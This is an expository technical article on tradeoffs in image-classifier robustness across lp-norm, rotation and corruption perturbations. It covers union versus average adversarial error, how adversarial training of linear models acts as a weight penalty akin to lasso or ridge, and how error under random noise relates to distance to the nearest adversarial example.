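# Tradeoffs between robustness to different kinds of perturbation: what the theoretical models show

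## What does it mean to be robust to one kind of change but not another?

An image classifier is a program, now almost always a neural network, that assigns each picture one label from a fixed list. Robustness is the ability to keep giving the right label when the picture changes in a way that should not affect the label. A network can be robust to one kind of change but not to another.

Suppose a network sorts small colour photographs into ten classes, and one of the photographs shows a ship. Someone could change every pixel by an amount too slight to notice, turn just four black pixels white, or rotate the picture by a few degrees. A person would still see a ship after any of these changes.

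Croce and Hein (2022), in *Adversarial Robustness against Multiple and Single lp-Threat Models via Quick Fine-Tuning*, tested a network trained to resist slight changes to every pixel. It labelled 83.7% of unaltered test images correctly. When an attacker could shift every pixel value by up to 8/255 of the full brightness range, accuracy fell to 48.1%. It fell to 7.7% when the attacker could instead distribute a fixed total amount of change across the image, enough to turn four black pixels white. Engstrom, Tran and colleagues (2017), in *Exploring the Landscape of Spatial Robustness*, tested rotation on a different network with the same kind of training. It got 21.0% right when an attacker could pick the worst rotation of up to 30 degrees. An ordinary network got 24.7%, so the training did not help against rotation and may have done some harm.

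Papers on this topic often use three collections of labelled images. MNIST contains greyscale handwritten digits of 28 by 28 pixels, or 784 numbers per image. CIFAR-10, the source of the figures above, contains colour photographs in ten classes. Each photograph is 32 by 32 pixels with three colour values per pixel, or 3,072 numbers. ImageNet contains much larger photographs in 1,000 classes.

### Perturbation sets and norms

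To a classifier an image is a list of d numbers, x = (x₁, …, x_d), here scaled to run from 0 to 1. A perturbation δ is a second list of d numbers that an attacker adds to the first. Three norms measure its size:

- the ℓ1 norm, ‖δ‖₁ = |δ₁| + … + |δ_d|, is the total change;
- the ℓ2 norm, ‖δ‖₂ = √(δ₁² + … + δ_d²), is the ordinary Euclidean length;
- the ℓ∞ norm, ‖δ‖∞ = max |δᵢ|, is the largest change to any single value.

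A perturbation set S contains the changes that the attacker may make, for example every δ with ‖δ‖∞ ≤ ε. Such a set is called a ball of radius ε, although the ℓ∞ ball is shaped like a cube and the ℓ1 ball like a diamond. A perturbation family is a type of change at any strength, so ℓ∞ noise is a family, and ℓ∞ noise of at most 8/255 is a set within it. Rotations of up to 30 degrees also form a perturbation set, but norms describe them badly. Engstrom and colleagues point out that a small rotation can look harmless and still be a large change in any of these norms, because it moves every edge in the picture.

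An ℓ1 budget allows an attack to change a few pixels drastically but doesn't require it to. In *How Much Do ℓ1 Attacks Need Concentrated Perturbations?*, Shirian, Vadaei and Hemmat (2026) kept the total budget fixed and capped the change to any single value. Across 18 combinations of attack, dataset and ordinarily trained network, caps of 32/255 or lower preserved a median 97% of the attack's success. In 11 of the 18, a cap of 8/255 or less still preserved at least 95%. Many successful ℓ1 attacks on ordinarily trained networks can therefore look much like faint noise. Results for adversarially trained networks varied more.

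Common corruptions are changes that nobody chose with the classifier in mind. Hendrycks and Dietterich (2019) built the standard test in *Benchmarking Neural Network Robustness to Common Corruptions and Perturbations*. The test applies 15 types of noise, blur, weather and digital distortion to ImageNet pictures, each at five severities. Hendrycks and Dietterich ask researchers not to train on these corruptions, so that the test measures how a network handles changes it has not seen.

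### Adversarial error and adversarial training

Tramèr and Boneh (2019), in *Adversarial Training and Robustness for Multiple Perturbations*, define the adversarial error of a classifier f on a perturbation set S as

R(f; S) = E[ max over δ in S of 1{f(x + δ) ≠ y} ],

where y is the correct label, 1{·} equals 1 if the statement in braces is true and 0 otherwise, and E averages over images. In words, it is the share of images for which at least one allowed perturbation produces a wrong label. The maximum stands inside the average because the attacker sees each image before choosing. (For a rotation, x + δ stands for the rotated image.) If S contains the option of doing nothing, adversarial error can never be lower than ordinary error.

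Researchers usually can't compute that maximum for a neural network. Instead, they run an attack, which searches for harmful perturbations, and count how often it succeeds. This gives only a lower bound on the error, since a better search might have found more. Verification methods give an upper bound by proving, for as many inputs as they can, that no perturbation in the set changes the label. The two bounds can be far apart. In *Provable robustness against all adversarial lp-perturbations for p ≥ 1* (Croce and Hein, 2019), attacks in the three norms defeated an ℓ∞-trained CIFAR-10 network on 52.5% of test images, while verification could not prove the network robust on any image. Most accuracy figures in this field come from attacks, so they tend to overstate robustness.

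Adversarial training puts the attack inside the training loop. Maini, Wong and Kolter (2020), in *Adversarial Robustness Against the Union of Multiple Perturbation Models*, write it as

minimise over θ: Σᵢ max over δ in S of L(f_θ(xᵢ + δ), yᵢ),

where θ stands for the network's adjustable weights and L is the loss, a smooth penalty for wrong or hesitant answers. For each training image the procedure takes several steps in the direction that raises the loss fastest, and after each step projects the result back into S if it has strayed outside. It then adjusts the weights to lower the loss on the perturbed image it has found. For rotations and shifts, where following the gradient works poorly, Engstrom and colleagues drew ten random transformations of each image and trained on the worst. In either case the designer must choose S before training starts, and nothing in the objective refers to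 any perturbation outside it.

### Why radii in different norms do not compare

A radius of 0.5 in ℓ2 and a radius of 12 in ℓ1 are numbers on different scales. The inequalities that connect the norms are

‖δ‖∞ ≤ ‖δ‖₂ ≤ √d · ‖δ‖∞ and ‖δ‖₂ ≤ ‖δ‖₁ ≤ √d · ‖δ‖₂.

The left-hand inequalities become equalities when only one value changes, and the right-hand ones when all d values change by the same amount. Theorists use these relations to carry a result from one norm to another, as *Benign Overfitting in Adversarial Training for Vision Transformers* (2026) does for an analysis built on ℓ2. But on CIFAR-10, where √d is about 55, a guarantee against every ℓ2 perturbation of length 0.5 implies, by these inequalities alone, guarantees only up to about 2.3/255 in ℓ∞ and 0.5 in ℓ1, below the usual test radii of 8/255 and 12.

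A perturbation at a corner of the ℓ∞ ball of radius 8/255 changes all 3,072 values in a CIFAR-10 image by 8/255, so its ℓ2 length is 8/255 × √3072, or about 1.74. The table gives the largest size in each norm that a perturbation from each set can reach on these images, given that no value can change by more than 1.

| Perturbation set | Largest ℓ∞ size | Largest ℓ2 size | Largest ℓ1 size |
|---|---|---|---|
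| ℓ∞, radius 8/255 | 0.031 | 1.74 | 96.4 |
| ℓ2, radius 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 27.7 |
| ℓ1, radius 12 | 1 | 3.46 | 12 |

Each set contains perturbations that lie far outside the other two. This matters because two perturbation sets can conflict only if neither contains the other. If one contains the other, robustness to the larger set implies robustness to the smaller. For ℓ1 and ℓ∞, neither ball contains the other when the ℓ1 radius is between ε∞ and d·ε∞, which is 0.03 to 96.4 on CIFAR-10 with ε∞ = 8/255.

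Published choices of radii do not always meet such a condition. *S2O* (2026), a paper on a training method, reports results for two sets of radii in current use. The first combines ℓ∞ at 2/255 with ℓ2 at 0.5 and ℓ1 at 12. The corners of this ℓ∞ ball have ℓ2 length 0.43, so the ball lies inside the ℓ2 ball and gives the attacker no additional options. The second combines ℓ∞ at 8/255 with ℓ2 at 1.5. The corners of this ℓ∞ ball have ℓ2 length 1.74, so they extend slightly beyond the ℓ2 ball. A claim about whether two norms conflict is therefore incomplete without the radii.

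### Three comparisons that are easy to confuse

People use "the robustness trade-off" to mean at least three different things. The best known is the trade-off between robustness and clean accuracy, which is accuracy on unaltered images. Engstrom and colleagues' ordinary CIFAR-10 network scored 92.6% on clean images, while their ℓ∞-trained network scored 80.2%. *VanillaBench* (2026) examines this loss of accuracy across the models on *RobustBench* (2020), a public leaderboard of robust classifiers. Its sample includes 98 CIFAR-10 models for ℓ∞ at 8/255 and only 20 for ℓ2 at 0.5, which shows that the field has put more effort into ℓ∞ robustness.

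Another comparison is between robustness to one perturbation set and robustness to a different one, ignoring clean accuracy. This comparison must distinguish a lack of protection from actual harm. The 7.7% under ℓ1 attack at the start of this section establishes only that ℓ∞ training gave little protection. Showing harm requires an ordinary network that does better under the same attack, and Engstrom and colleagues report one on MNIST. Under the worst combination of rotation and shift, the ordinary network scored 26.0% and the ℓ∞-trained network 1.2%. The harm came from the shifts. Under rotation alone the two networks scored about the same, at 71% and 72%, but under shifts of up to three pixels the ordinary network scored 89.8% and the ℓ∞-trained network 34.1%.

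Training against one kind of attack can reduce robustness to a second kind, even when training against the second improves robustness to the first. *Stabilizing Multi-Attack Adversarial Training via Bandit Optimization* (2025) reports that on CIFAR-10, training against ℓp attacks improved robustness to most "semantic" attacks, which alter an image in ways other than small, bounded changes to its pixels. Training against most semantic attacks, in contrast, tended to lower ℓp robustness. But the experiment started from a network that was already ℓ∞-robust, so it had ℓp robustness to lose.

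Finally, robustness can be measured by worst-case or average-case error. Adversarial error counts an image as misclassified if any allowed perturbation makes the classifier get it wrong, whereas Hendrycks and Dietterich average accuracy over corruptions drawn without regard to the classifier. The two measures can give very different results for the same set of changes. Engstrom and colleagues' ordinary CIFAR-10 network was right 60.9% of the time under random rotations and shifts, but 2.8% of the time under the worst rotation and shift for each image. The ℓ∞-trained network scored 58.3% and 6.0%, so which network is more robust to rotations and shifts depends on the measure.

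### Average error and union error

Tramèr and Boneh define two ways to combine a classifier's errors against several perturbation sets S₁, …, Sₙ into a single score. Average error is the mean of the adversarial errors for each set, (1/n) Σᵢ R(f; Sᵢ). Union error, R(f; S₁ ∪ … ∪ Sₙ), is the error against an attacker who can use whichever set works on each image. If a classifier withstands one attack only on images 1 to 5 out of ten, and another only on images 6 to 10, its average error is 50% and its union error is 100%.

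Union error is always at least as high as average error, and union accuracy is at most the lowest accuracy on any one set. Union accuracy can also be lower than the accuracy on every individual set, as it was when Croce and Hein briefly retrained the network from the opening example on the worst of the three attacks for each image. All figures are percentages of correct answers.

| Network | Clean | ℓ∞ (8/255) | ℓ2 (0.5) | ℓ1 (12) | Average | Union |
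|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Trained against ℓ∞ | 83.7 | 48.1 | 59.8 | 7.7 | 38.5 | 7.7 |
| Retrained on the worst of three | 82.2 | 45.2 | 67.0 | 46.1 | 52.8 | 42.2 |

In the first row, the average hides an almost complete failure under ℓ1. In the second, about 3% of images are classified correctly under the ℓ∞ attack but misclassified under one of the others. The union is the natural measure for security, since a real attacker is not limited to one norm. The average is more convenient for proving impossibility, because a lower bound on average error also holds for the union. Tramèr and Boneh, for example, call two perturbation sets mutually exclusive when no classifier's average error is better than guessing. It is worth checking which measure a paper means, since *Generalist++* (2025) uses "union robustness" for the average of ℓ∞ and ℓ2 accuracy.

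### The linear model

Neural networks are too complicated for most exact results, so theorists mostly study linear classifiers. A linear classifier multiplies each input value by a weight, adds up the products and a constant b, and outputs the sign of the total, +1 or −1, written sign(w·x + b). The points where w·x + b = 0 form a flat boundary between the two outputs. For a point x with label y, the margin y(w·x + b) is positive when the output is correct, and dividing it by ‖w‖₂ then gives the point's Euclidean distance from the boundary. *From Approximation to Emergence* (Zhao, 2026) gives the version for other norms, in which the dual norm of w replaces ‖w‖₂.

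*Adversarially Robust Generalization Requires More Data* (Schmidt, Santurkar and colleagues, 2018) uses a simple two-class Gaussian model. The label y is +1 or −1 with equal probability, and x then follows a normal distribution with mean yθ and the same variance σ² in every coordinate, so the classes form two round clouds centred on θ and −θ. Real images are not distributed like this, but Schmidt and colleagues regard the simplicity as a strength, because if robustness is hard to learn even in this model, it is unsurprising that it is hard to learn on real data.

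Errors in this model have exact formulas. Let Φ(t) be the probability that a standard normal variable falls below t, so that Φ(0) = 50% and Φ(−2) = 2.3%. With b = 0, the margin y(w·x) is itself normal, with mean w·θ and standard deviation σ‖w‖₂, and the classifier errs when the margin is negative. Its error is therefore

Φ( −w·θ / (σ‖w‖₂) ),

which is smallest when w points along θ.

With 10,000 coordinates, every entry of θ equal to 0.02, and σ = 1, each coordinate alone is a weak predictor of the label, but together they give ‖θ‖₂ = 2 and an error of 2.3%. If an attacker moves every coordinate by 0.02 towards the other class, a fiftieth of the noise's standard deviation, both classes become centered on the origin and the error rises to 50%. If the attacker instead moves a single coordinate by 2, a perturbation of the same Euclidean length, the average distance to the boundary shrinks from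 2 to 1.98 and the error rises to only 2.4%.

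## Why does adversarial training of a linear model act as a penalty on its weights?

In the Gaussian example with 10,000 coordinates, moving every coordinate by 0.02 made the classifier useless, while moving one coordinate by 2 hardly mattered. This difference comes from the weights. The most a perturbation can lower a linear model's score depends only on the radius and a norm of the weight vector, so it is the same for every input. Training on worst-case perturbations therefore penalizes large weights, and the perturbation set determines which norm measures their size.

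### The worst perturbation of a linear score

Adding a perturbation δ to an input x changes its margin, y(w·x + b), by y(w·δ). The attacker makes this change as negative as the perturbation set allows.

- In ℓ∞, every coordinate can move by ε regardless of the others. The attacker moves each one by the full ε in the harmful direction, which lowers the margin by ε(|w₁| + … + |w_d|) = ε‖w‖₁.
- In ℓ1, each unit of budget spent on coordinate i lowers the margin by |wᵢ|. The attacker spends everything on the largest weight and lowers the margin by ε‖w‖∞.
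- In ℓ2, the attacker moves straight towards the boundary, along w or against it, and lowers the margin by ε‖w‖₂.

The general rule uses the dual norm of w, written ‖w‖*, which is the largest value of w·δ over all δ with ‖δ‖ ≤ 1. Norm balls are symmetric, so the attacker can reach −‖w‖* as easily as ‖w‖*, and a radius of ε multiplies the result by ε:

min over ‖δ‖ ≤ ε of y(w·(x + δ) + b) = y(w·x + b) − ε‖w‖*.

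The ℓ1 and ℓ∞ norms are dual to each other, and ℓ2 is its own dual. An attacker who can choose among several perturbation sets subtracts the largest of their penalties. On images the formula gives an upper limit on the damage, because pixel values must stay between 0 and 1.

In the 10,000-coordinate example every weight is 0.02, so ‖w‖₁ = 200 and ‖w‖∞ = 0.02, and the average margin is 4. The ℓ∞ attack of radius 0.02 lowers every margin by 0.02 × 200 = 4. The ℓ1 attack of radius 2 lowers it by 0.04. For any weights and any norm, the adversarial error in the Gaussian model with b = 0 is

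Φ( (ε‖w‖* − w·θ) / (σ‖w‖₂) ).

### A penalty inside the loss

A classification loss L falls as the margin rises, so its largest value over the perturbation set is L(y(w·x + b) − ε‖w‖*). For the logistic loss, this is log(1 + exp(−y(w·x + b) + ε‖w‖*)). Training can therefore minimise the worst-case loss directly over w and b, without searching for a perturbation.

In regression the target y is a number and the model predicts x·β. An attacker can shift the prediction by up to ε‖β‖* in either direction, and does most damage by pushing it further from y. If r = y − x·β is the error before the attack, the squared error becomes

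(|r| + ε‖β‖*)² = r² + 2ε‖β‖*|r| + ε²‖β‖*².

Ribeiro, Bach and colleagues (2023), in *Regularization properties of adversarially-trained linear regression*, derive both results from a theorem that covers convex losses in general.

Ordinary regularisation adds a penalty on the weights outside the loss. Ridge regression minimises the mean squared error plus λ‖β‖₂², which shrinks all the weights. The lasso uses λ‖β‖₁ instead, which sets many of them to exactly zero. Both penalties depend only on the weights. Adversarial training puts the penalty inside the loss, so its effect also depends on how well the model fits the data. When the square is expanded, the middle term multiplies the norm of the weights by the size of the error, so large weights are penalised more when the model fits badly.

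Adversarial training also penalizes the weights of a linear classifier. *Revisiting Adversarial Risk* (Suggala, Prasad and colleagues, 2019) shows that the adversarial logistic loss exceeds the ordinary loss by at most ε‖w‖*, and by at least half of that times the share of inputs the classifier gets wrong. These bounds hold because the slope of the logistic loss is never steeper than 1 and is at least ½ wherever the margin is negative. The loss is nearly flat at large positive margins, so lowering such a margin by ε‖w‖* adds almost nothing. If the classifier makes no errors, the lower bound on the penalty is zero.

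### Support vector machines and the attacker's budget

Xu, Caramanis and Mannor (2008), in *Robustness and Regularization of Support Vector Machines*, describe an attacker whose effect is exactly a penalty added outside the loss. A support vector machine is a linear classifier trained with the hinge loss, max(0, 1 − margin), plus a penalty on the norm of w. The attacker has one budget for the whole training set, ‖δ₁‖ + … + ‖δₙ‖ ≤ c, and may divide it among the n examples in any way. If no linear classifier gets every training example right, the largest total hinge loss the attacker can cause equals the ordinary total plus c‖w‖*.

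The proof uses a bound on the hinge loss, which rises by at most one unit for each unit that a margin falls. However the attacker divides the budget, the attack can therefore add at most c‖w‖* to the loss. The loss on a misclassified example rises by the full unit, and every linear classifier misclassifies at least one example, so the attacker can reach this limit by using the whole budget on that example.

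Adversarial training, in contrast, limits the disturbance to each example separately. Xu and colleagues consider such uncertainty sets overly conservative. If each of n examples can move by c, the total disturbance can reach nc, and the penalty's coefficient can grow with the size of the training set.

On separable data, however, adversarial training with separate budgets may not shrink the weights at all. Suppose some classifier puts every training example on the correct side of its boundary and more than ε from it, measured in the attacker's norm. Multiplying w and b by a large enough constant leaves the boundary in place and raises every attacked margin, y(w·x + b) − ε‖w‖*, above 1. The adversarial hinge loss is then zero and stays zero as the weights grow further. Adversarial training therefore constrains the direction of w but not its length, whereas a support vector machine still penalizes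 length. Xu and colleagues' equivalence can also fail on separable data, in which case their penalty is only an upper bound on the damage. The same happens with some widely used transformations, such as the Gaussian kernel, because they always make the training data separable.

### Regression at small and large radii

Adversarial regression differs most clearly from ridge and lasso when the model has more weights than training examples, so that many weight vectors fit the data perfectly. The one with the smallest norm is called the minimum-norm interpolator. Ribeiro and colleagues prove that, if the training inputs are linearly independent, adversarial training produces the interpolator with the smallest dual norm as long as the perturbation radius doesn't exceed a positive threshold, but not beyond it. Ridge reaches its minimum-norm interpolator only in the limit as λ goes to zero.

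The expanded square shows why adversarial training fits every training example when ε is small. Suppose the model fits every example, and we then allow a small error r on example i. The middle term adds 2ε‖β‖*·r/n to the average loss, but the error also allows smaller weights. If αᵢ is the reduction in ‖β‖* for each unit of error allowed on example i, the last term falls by about 2ε²‖β‖*·αᵢ·r. The increase is proportional to ε and the decrease to ε², so for small ε the error raises the total loss. No such error lowers the loss as long as ε ≤ 1/(n·max|αᵢ|), which is the threshold in the theorem. In a simulation with 60 examples and 200 features, the training error of adversarial regression dropped abruptly to zero at the predicted radius, while the errors of ridge and lasso declined gradually.

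Even a tiny attack radius therefore affects which solution training finds. Training against ℓ∞ attacks with a radius far too small to matter in practice still leads to the interpolator with the smallest ℓ1 norm, and training against equally small ℓ2 attacks leads to the one with the smallest ℓ2 norm. Without an attacker, which interpolator training finds depends on the optimiser.

When the attack radius ε is large enough, adversarial training sets all weights to zero. Ribeiro and colleagues show that β = 0 is optimal exactly when ε ≥ ‖Xᵀy‖/‖y‖₁, where X contains the training inputs as rows, y is the list of targets, and ‖·‖ is the attacker's norm. Beyond this radius, using the inputs adds more error under attack than it removes by improving the fit.

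Ribeiro and colleagues illustrate both extremes with a single training example that has target 1 and an input x of Euclidean length 1. The best weights under ℓ2 attack have the form β = αx, and for α between 0 and 1 the attacked error is (1 − α) + εα. This is linear in α, so the minimum is at α = 1, a perfect fit, when ε is below 1 and at α = 0 when ε is above 1. Ridge regression instead minimises (1 − α)² + λα², which gives α = 1/(1 + λ). As λ grows from 0, this α falls smoothly from 1 towards 0, and it stays strictly between them for every positive λ.

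### When the solution matches lasso or ridge

Between the two thresholds, adversarial regression can follow the same solution path as lasso or ridge. Ribeiro and colleagues give sufficient conditions: every target is positive, every input feature averages zero over the training set, and the weights are small enough that no prediction exceeds its target. No error is then negative, and the average prediction is zero, so the average absolute error equals the average target. The middle term therefore becomes 2ε‖β‖* times the average target, which is constant, and the objective is the mean squared error plus a penalty that depends only on ‖β‖*. With an ℓ∞ attacker, the solution is also a lasso solution for some λ, although no simple formula converts ε into λ. With an ℓ2 attacker, it is a ridge solution.

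The match holds approximately under weaker conditions, when there are many examples and the inputs follow a distribution symmetric around zero. Ribeiro and colleagues tested it on a standard dataset of 442 diabetes patients with ten measurements each. As the radius varied, the weights from ℓ∞ training followed almost the same curves as the lasso weights, even where the sufficient conditions failed. *Surprises in adversarially-trained linear regression* (Ribeiro, Zachariah and Schön, 2022) compared ℓ2 training with ridge on the same data. The one visible difference was that ridge weights declined slowly as λ grew, while the ℓ2-trained weights all collapsed to zero at a radius of about 0.3.

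With squared error, no such match holds for all data. Bertsimas and Copenhaver (2014), in *Characterization of the equivalence of robustification and regularization*, identify which combinations of loss and perturbation set let the robust loss separate exactly into the ordinary loss plus a penalty. If each example has its own budget, the separation is exact for the sum of absolute errors, because the attack adds ε‖β‖* to every error whatever its size. It is also exact for the largest absolute error, but not for least squares. They show that where the separation fails, the robust solutions at all radii and the penalised solutions at all penalty strengths may have no point in common, so rescaling λ cannot always make them match.

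Limiting the attacker in a different way gives exactly the square-root lasso, a variant of the lasso whose error term is not squared. Let each row of X be a training input and each column a feature. Adversarial training limits the change to each row, whereas Xu, Caramanis and Mannor, in *Robust Regression and Lasso* (2008), limit the change to each column, so that the changes to one feature across the whole dataset have Euclidean length at most c. The worst-case error is then ‖y − Xβ‖₂ + c‖β‖₁, which is the square-root lasso objective.

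Square-root lasso and ℓ∞ adversarial training are easier to tune than the lasso, because a good value of λ for the lasso grows with the noise in the targets, which is usually unknown. Ribeiro and colleagues prove an error bound for ℓ∞ training with a radius that is proportional to √(log d / n) and does not depend on the noise level. This is plausible because noisier targets produce larger errors, and through the middle term, larger errors increase the penalty on the same weights without any change to ε.

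### Random noise instead of an attacker

Many researchers train on inputs with random noise added, which also amounts to a penalty but a much weaker one. Let the noise ξ have independent coordinates with mean zero and variance σ². The prediction error becomes r − ξ·β, and ξ·β has mean zero and variance σ²‖β‖₂², so the expected squared error is

r² + σ²‖β‖₂².

This is exactly ridge regression. The middle term vanishes because random noise pushes the prediction towards the target as often as away from it. *Training with Noise is Equivalent to Tikhonov Regularization* (Bishop, 1995) extended the idea to neural networks (Tikhonov regularisation is the general form of ridge).

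In 100 dimensions, noise with σ = 0.1 in each coordinate has a typical Euclidean length of σ√100 = 1. An ℓ2 attacker with ε = 1 can add a perturbation of the same length. If the weights β have length 1 and fit an example perfectly, noise raises the expected squared error from 0 to 0.01, while the attacker raises it to 1. In d dimensions, the attacker's squared error on such an example is d times that of the noise, because a random perturbation points mostly in directions that barely affect the prediction, while the attacker's perturbation lies entirely along β. If the model already has an error of 1 on the example, noise raises the expected squared error to 1.01 and the attacker raises it to 4.

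Noise training does not stay equivalent to ridge when the task is classification. Wager, Wang and Liang (2013), in *Dropout Training as Adaptive Regularization*, show that in logistic regression the noise penalty is approximately

½σ²‖w‖₂² · Σᵢ pᵢ(1 − pᵢ),

where pᵢ is the predicted probability that example i belongs to the positive class. The factor pᵢ(1 − pᵢ) is 0.25 for an undecided prediction and about 0.01 for one made with 99% confidence. Confident predictions thus reduce the penalty, much as large margins reduce the effect of an attacker. But noise with equal variance in every coordinate always measures the weights by their ℓ2 norm, so it cannot favour the sparse weights that ℓ∞ training produces.

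### Sparse and spread weights

In 100 dimensions, the weight vectors (1, 0, …, 0) and (0.1, 0.1, …, 0.1) both have ℓ2 norm 1, so Gaussian noise and ℓ2 attacks affect their scores equally. Their ℓ1 norms are 1 and 10, so an ℓ∞ attack of a given size can shift the second vector's score ten times as far as the first's. Their ℓ∞ norms are 1 and 0.1, so an ℓ1 attack of a given size can shift the second vector's score only a tenth as far.

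We can see how this affects errors in the Gaussian model with σ = 1 and class means at θ and −θ. We set the first entry of θ to 2 and each of the other 99 to 2/11, or about 0.18, so one feature is strong and 99 are weak. Both weight vectors then have an average margin of 2. The table also includes the most accurate classifier on clean inputs, whose weights point along θ.

| Weights | Clean error | ℓ∞, radius 0.2 | ℓ2, radius 1 | ℓ1, radius 2 |
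|---|---|---|---|---|
| (1, 0, …, 0) | 2.3% | 3.6% | 15.9% | 50% |
| (0.1, …, 0.1) | 2.3% | 50% | 15.9% | 3.6% |
| Along θ | 0.35% | 11.2% | 4.5% | 11.2% |

Adversarial training with unlimited data would also produce the first two rows. Under ℓ∞ attack at radius 0.2, the attacker can shift a weak feature by more than its mean of 0.18, so the feature's best weight is zero and the model uses only the strong feature. Under ℓ1 attack at radius 2, the attacker perturbs the feature with the largest weight. Raising the strong feature's weight above the rest adds 2 to the average margin per unit of weight, but the attack removes the same amount, so the best weights are equal.

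Compared with the most accurate classifier, ℓ∞ training here reduces ℓ∞ error from 11.2% to 3.6% but harms ℓ1 robustness, raising ℓ1 error from 11.2% to 50%. This harm is avoidable, since weights along θ keep both errors at 11.2%.

The weights in this example are spread over useful features, but weights on useless features can make a model just as vulnerable. Suggala and colleagues consider data in which only k of d coordinates carry information about the label. They take the ideal weights w° on those k coordinates and add a weight of ±1/√(d − k) on each of the others. The added weights have a combined ℓ2 norm of only 1, and if w° is long enough they raise the clean error by at most two percentage points. Their combined ℓ1 norm is √(d − k), which grows without limit as useless coordinates are added. An ℓ∞ attack of radius 2‖w°‖₂²/√(d − k) can then change the output on at least 95% of inputs.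 With 10,000 useless coordinates and ‖w°‖₂ = 3, this radius is 0.18, less than a fifth of the noise's standard deviation. An ℓ1 penalty increases with each of these small weights, even though they barely affect clean accuracy.

*A First Course in Sparse Optimization* (2026) presents the lasso's sparsity as a consequence of robustness, because the worst-case disturbance makes it best to rely only on the most stable features. This reasoning doesn't hold for every kind of disturbance. Training against an ℓ1 attacker penalises the largest weight, which favours spreading weight over many features.

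### Training in one norm and testing in another

A model trained in one norm keeps the corresponding dual norm small, and its exposure in another norm depends on how far the two can diverge. For ℓ2 training and ℓ∞ testing the relevant inequality is ‖β‖₁ ≤ √d·‖β‖₂. Ribeiro and colleagues use it to bound the effect of an ℓ∞ attack on the minimum-ℓ2-norm interpolator. Let A be the expected squared error on new inputs under an ℓ∞ attack of radius ε_test, and C the expected squared error without an attack. Then

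√A − √C ≤ ε_test‖β‖₁ ≤ √d · ε_test‖β‖₂.

Ribeiro and colleagues write the right-hand side in terms of quantities a user can compute from the training run. At the largest radius ε₀ for which training still interpolates, the adversarial training error is ε₀²‖β‖₂², because every ordinary error is zero. The bound is therefore √d times ε_test/ε₀ times the square root of that training error. If the test attack is also in ℓ2, the bound holds without the factor √d.

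For an input the size of a CIFAR-10 image and weights of ℓ2 norm 1, an ℓ2 attack of radius 0.5 shifts the score by at most 0.5, while an ℓ∞ attack of radius 8/255 can shift it by up to 1.74. This larger shift is √d times the attack radius, a maximum reached only when all the weights have the same magnitude. The same ℓ∞ attack would shift the score of a sparse ℓ2-trained model far less.

Adding features can therefore help or hurt, depending on the attack. In experiments with 60 training examples, Ribeiro and colleagues found that ε₀ grew as they added features, and the interpolator became more robust to attacks in the norm used to select it. They note that the ℓ2 interpolator can become less robust to ℓ∞ attacks as features are added. Even when the training and test attacks used the same norm, training at the test attack's radius did not always give the lowest error under attack.

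The inequalities are more favourable for an ℓ∞-trained model, but only for attacks of equal radius. A small ℓ1 norm of the weights guarantees that their ℓ2 and ℓ∞ norms are at least as small, and ℓ1 and ℓ2 balls lie inside the ℓ∞ ball of the same radius. In the 100-dimensional example, the ℓ1 radius was ten times the ℓ∞ radius, and the sparse weights failed completely. The usual ℓ1 and ℓ∞ radii on CIFAR-10 differ by a factor of more than 380.

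### Networks that are locally linear

The theory applies exactly to a network with no non-linear steps. If the network first multiplies the input by a matrix S and then takes the product with β, its overall weights are Sᵀβ, and Ribeiro and colleagues show that adversarial training penalises ‖Sᵀβ‖*. This penalty applies to the layers' combined weights, so it differs from penalising each layer's weights separately.

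Most networks are non-linear, but many are close to linear over short distances. Near an input x, the score f(x + δ) is approximately f(x) + ∇f(x)·δ, where the gradient ∇f(x) is how fast the score changes with each input value. The gradient takes the place of w, so the worst perturbation of size ε lowers the margin by about ε‖∇f(x)‖*. For networks built from ReLU units, which output either zero or their input, the approximation is exact as long as the perturbation doesn't switch any unit on or off.

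Unlike w, the gradient varies between inputs. A network can have a sparse gradient at one image and a spread-out one at another, so its relative exposure to ℓ1 and ℓ∞ attacks can differ from image to image. The gradient can also vary within a single perturbation set, so Suggala and colleagues prove only an upper bound for non-linear classifiers with the logistic loss. The adversarial loss exceeds the ordinary loss by at most ε times the average, over inputs, of the largest ‖∇f(x + δ)‖* over perturbations δ in the set. Finding that largest gradient still requires a hard search, which the linear formula avoids.

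Noise training has a similar limit. Bishop showed that for squared error the noise penalty reduces to a penalty on the network's first derivatives. *Staying on the Manifold* (2025) explains why this happens when a network nearly fits its training data. The other term in the expansion is multiplied by the training error, so it disappears when that error does. The first-derivative penalty favours a small gradient at each training point, but a network can be flat at a point and steep a short distance away. The linear formula would then overstate the network's robustness, and an attack that follows the gradient could miss nearby errors, a failure known as gradient masking.

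## How is error under random noise tied to the nearest adversarial example?

Measuring a network's adversarial error requires searching for harmful perturbations, and the search can miss some. Error under random noise is easier to measure, by adding noise to an image many times and counting the wrong answers. For a linear classifier, the error rate under noise determines the exact ℓ2 distance from the image to the nearest error, and for many neural networks it gives a good estimate. It leaves the ℓ∞ and ℓ1 distances largely undetermined.

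### The half-space formula

Suppose a linear classifier labels an image x correctly, and x lies at Euclidean distance r from the boundary. If noise does not change the correct label, the errors fill the half-space beyond the boundary. Now add Gaussian noise with variance σ² in every coordinate. Only the part of the noise perpendicular to the boundary can carry the image across. That part is a single normal variable with standard deviation σ, however many coordinates the image has. The error rate in noise, μ, is the probability that it exceeds r in the harmful direction:

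μ = Φ(−r/σ), and therefore r = −σΦ⁻¹(μ).

Here Φ⁻¹ is the inverse of Φ, so Φ⁻¹(0.01) = −2.33. *Adversarial Examples Are a Natural Consequence of Test Error in Noise* (Ford, Gilmer and colleagues, 2019) gives the example of a linear classifier with 1% error at σ = 0.1. Its nearest error is at distance 0.23. This distance does not depend on the dimension d, but the typical length of the noise is σ√d. In three dimensions that length is 0.17, less than the distance to the boundary. In the 3,072 dimensions of a CIFAR-10 image it is 5.54, almost 24 times the distance. A chosen perturbation of length 0.23 can therefore cause an error even though 99% of random perturbations of length about 5.54 do not.

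The boundary moves away only slowly as the error rate in noise falls. At σ = 0.1, an error rate of one in a million puts the boundary 0.48 away, and one in a billion puts it 0.60 away. Ford and colleagues calculate that even at σ = 0.6, which is very heavy noise, the nearest error would lie more than 5 away only if the error rate were below 10⁻¹⁵, which is too low to confirm by sampling.

### Random directions and the factor √d

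In *Robustness of classifiers*, Fawzi, Moosavi-Dezfooli and Frossard (2016) ask how far an image must move in a random direction before its label changes. If the boundary is flat, moving a distance t brings the image closer to it by t times the cosine of the angle between the movement and the shortest path to the boundary. In d dimensions this cosine is typically about 1/√d, so the image must move about √d times the shortest distance. For the ImageNet networks they tested, √d is about 400. For any single direction this factor is only an order of magnitude, since some random directions run almost parallel to the boundary.

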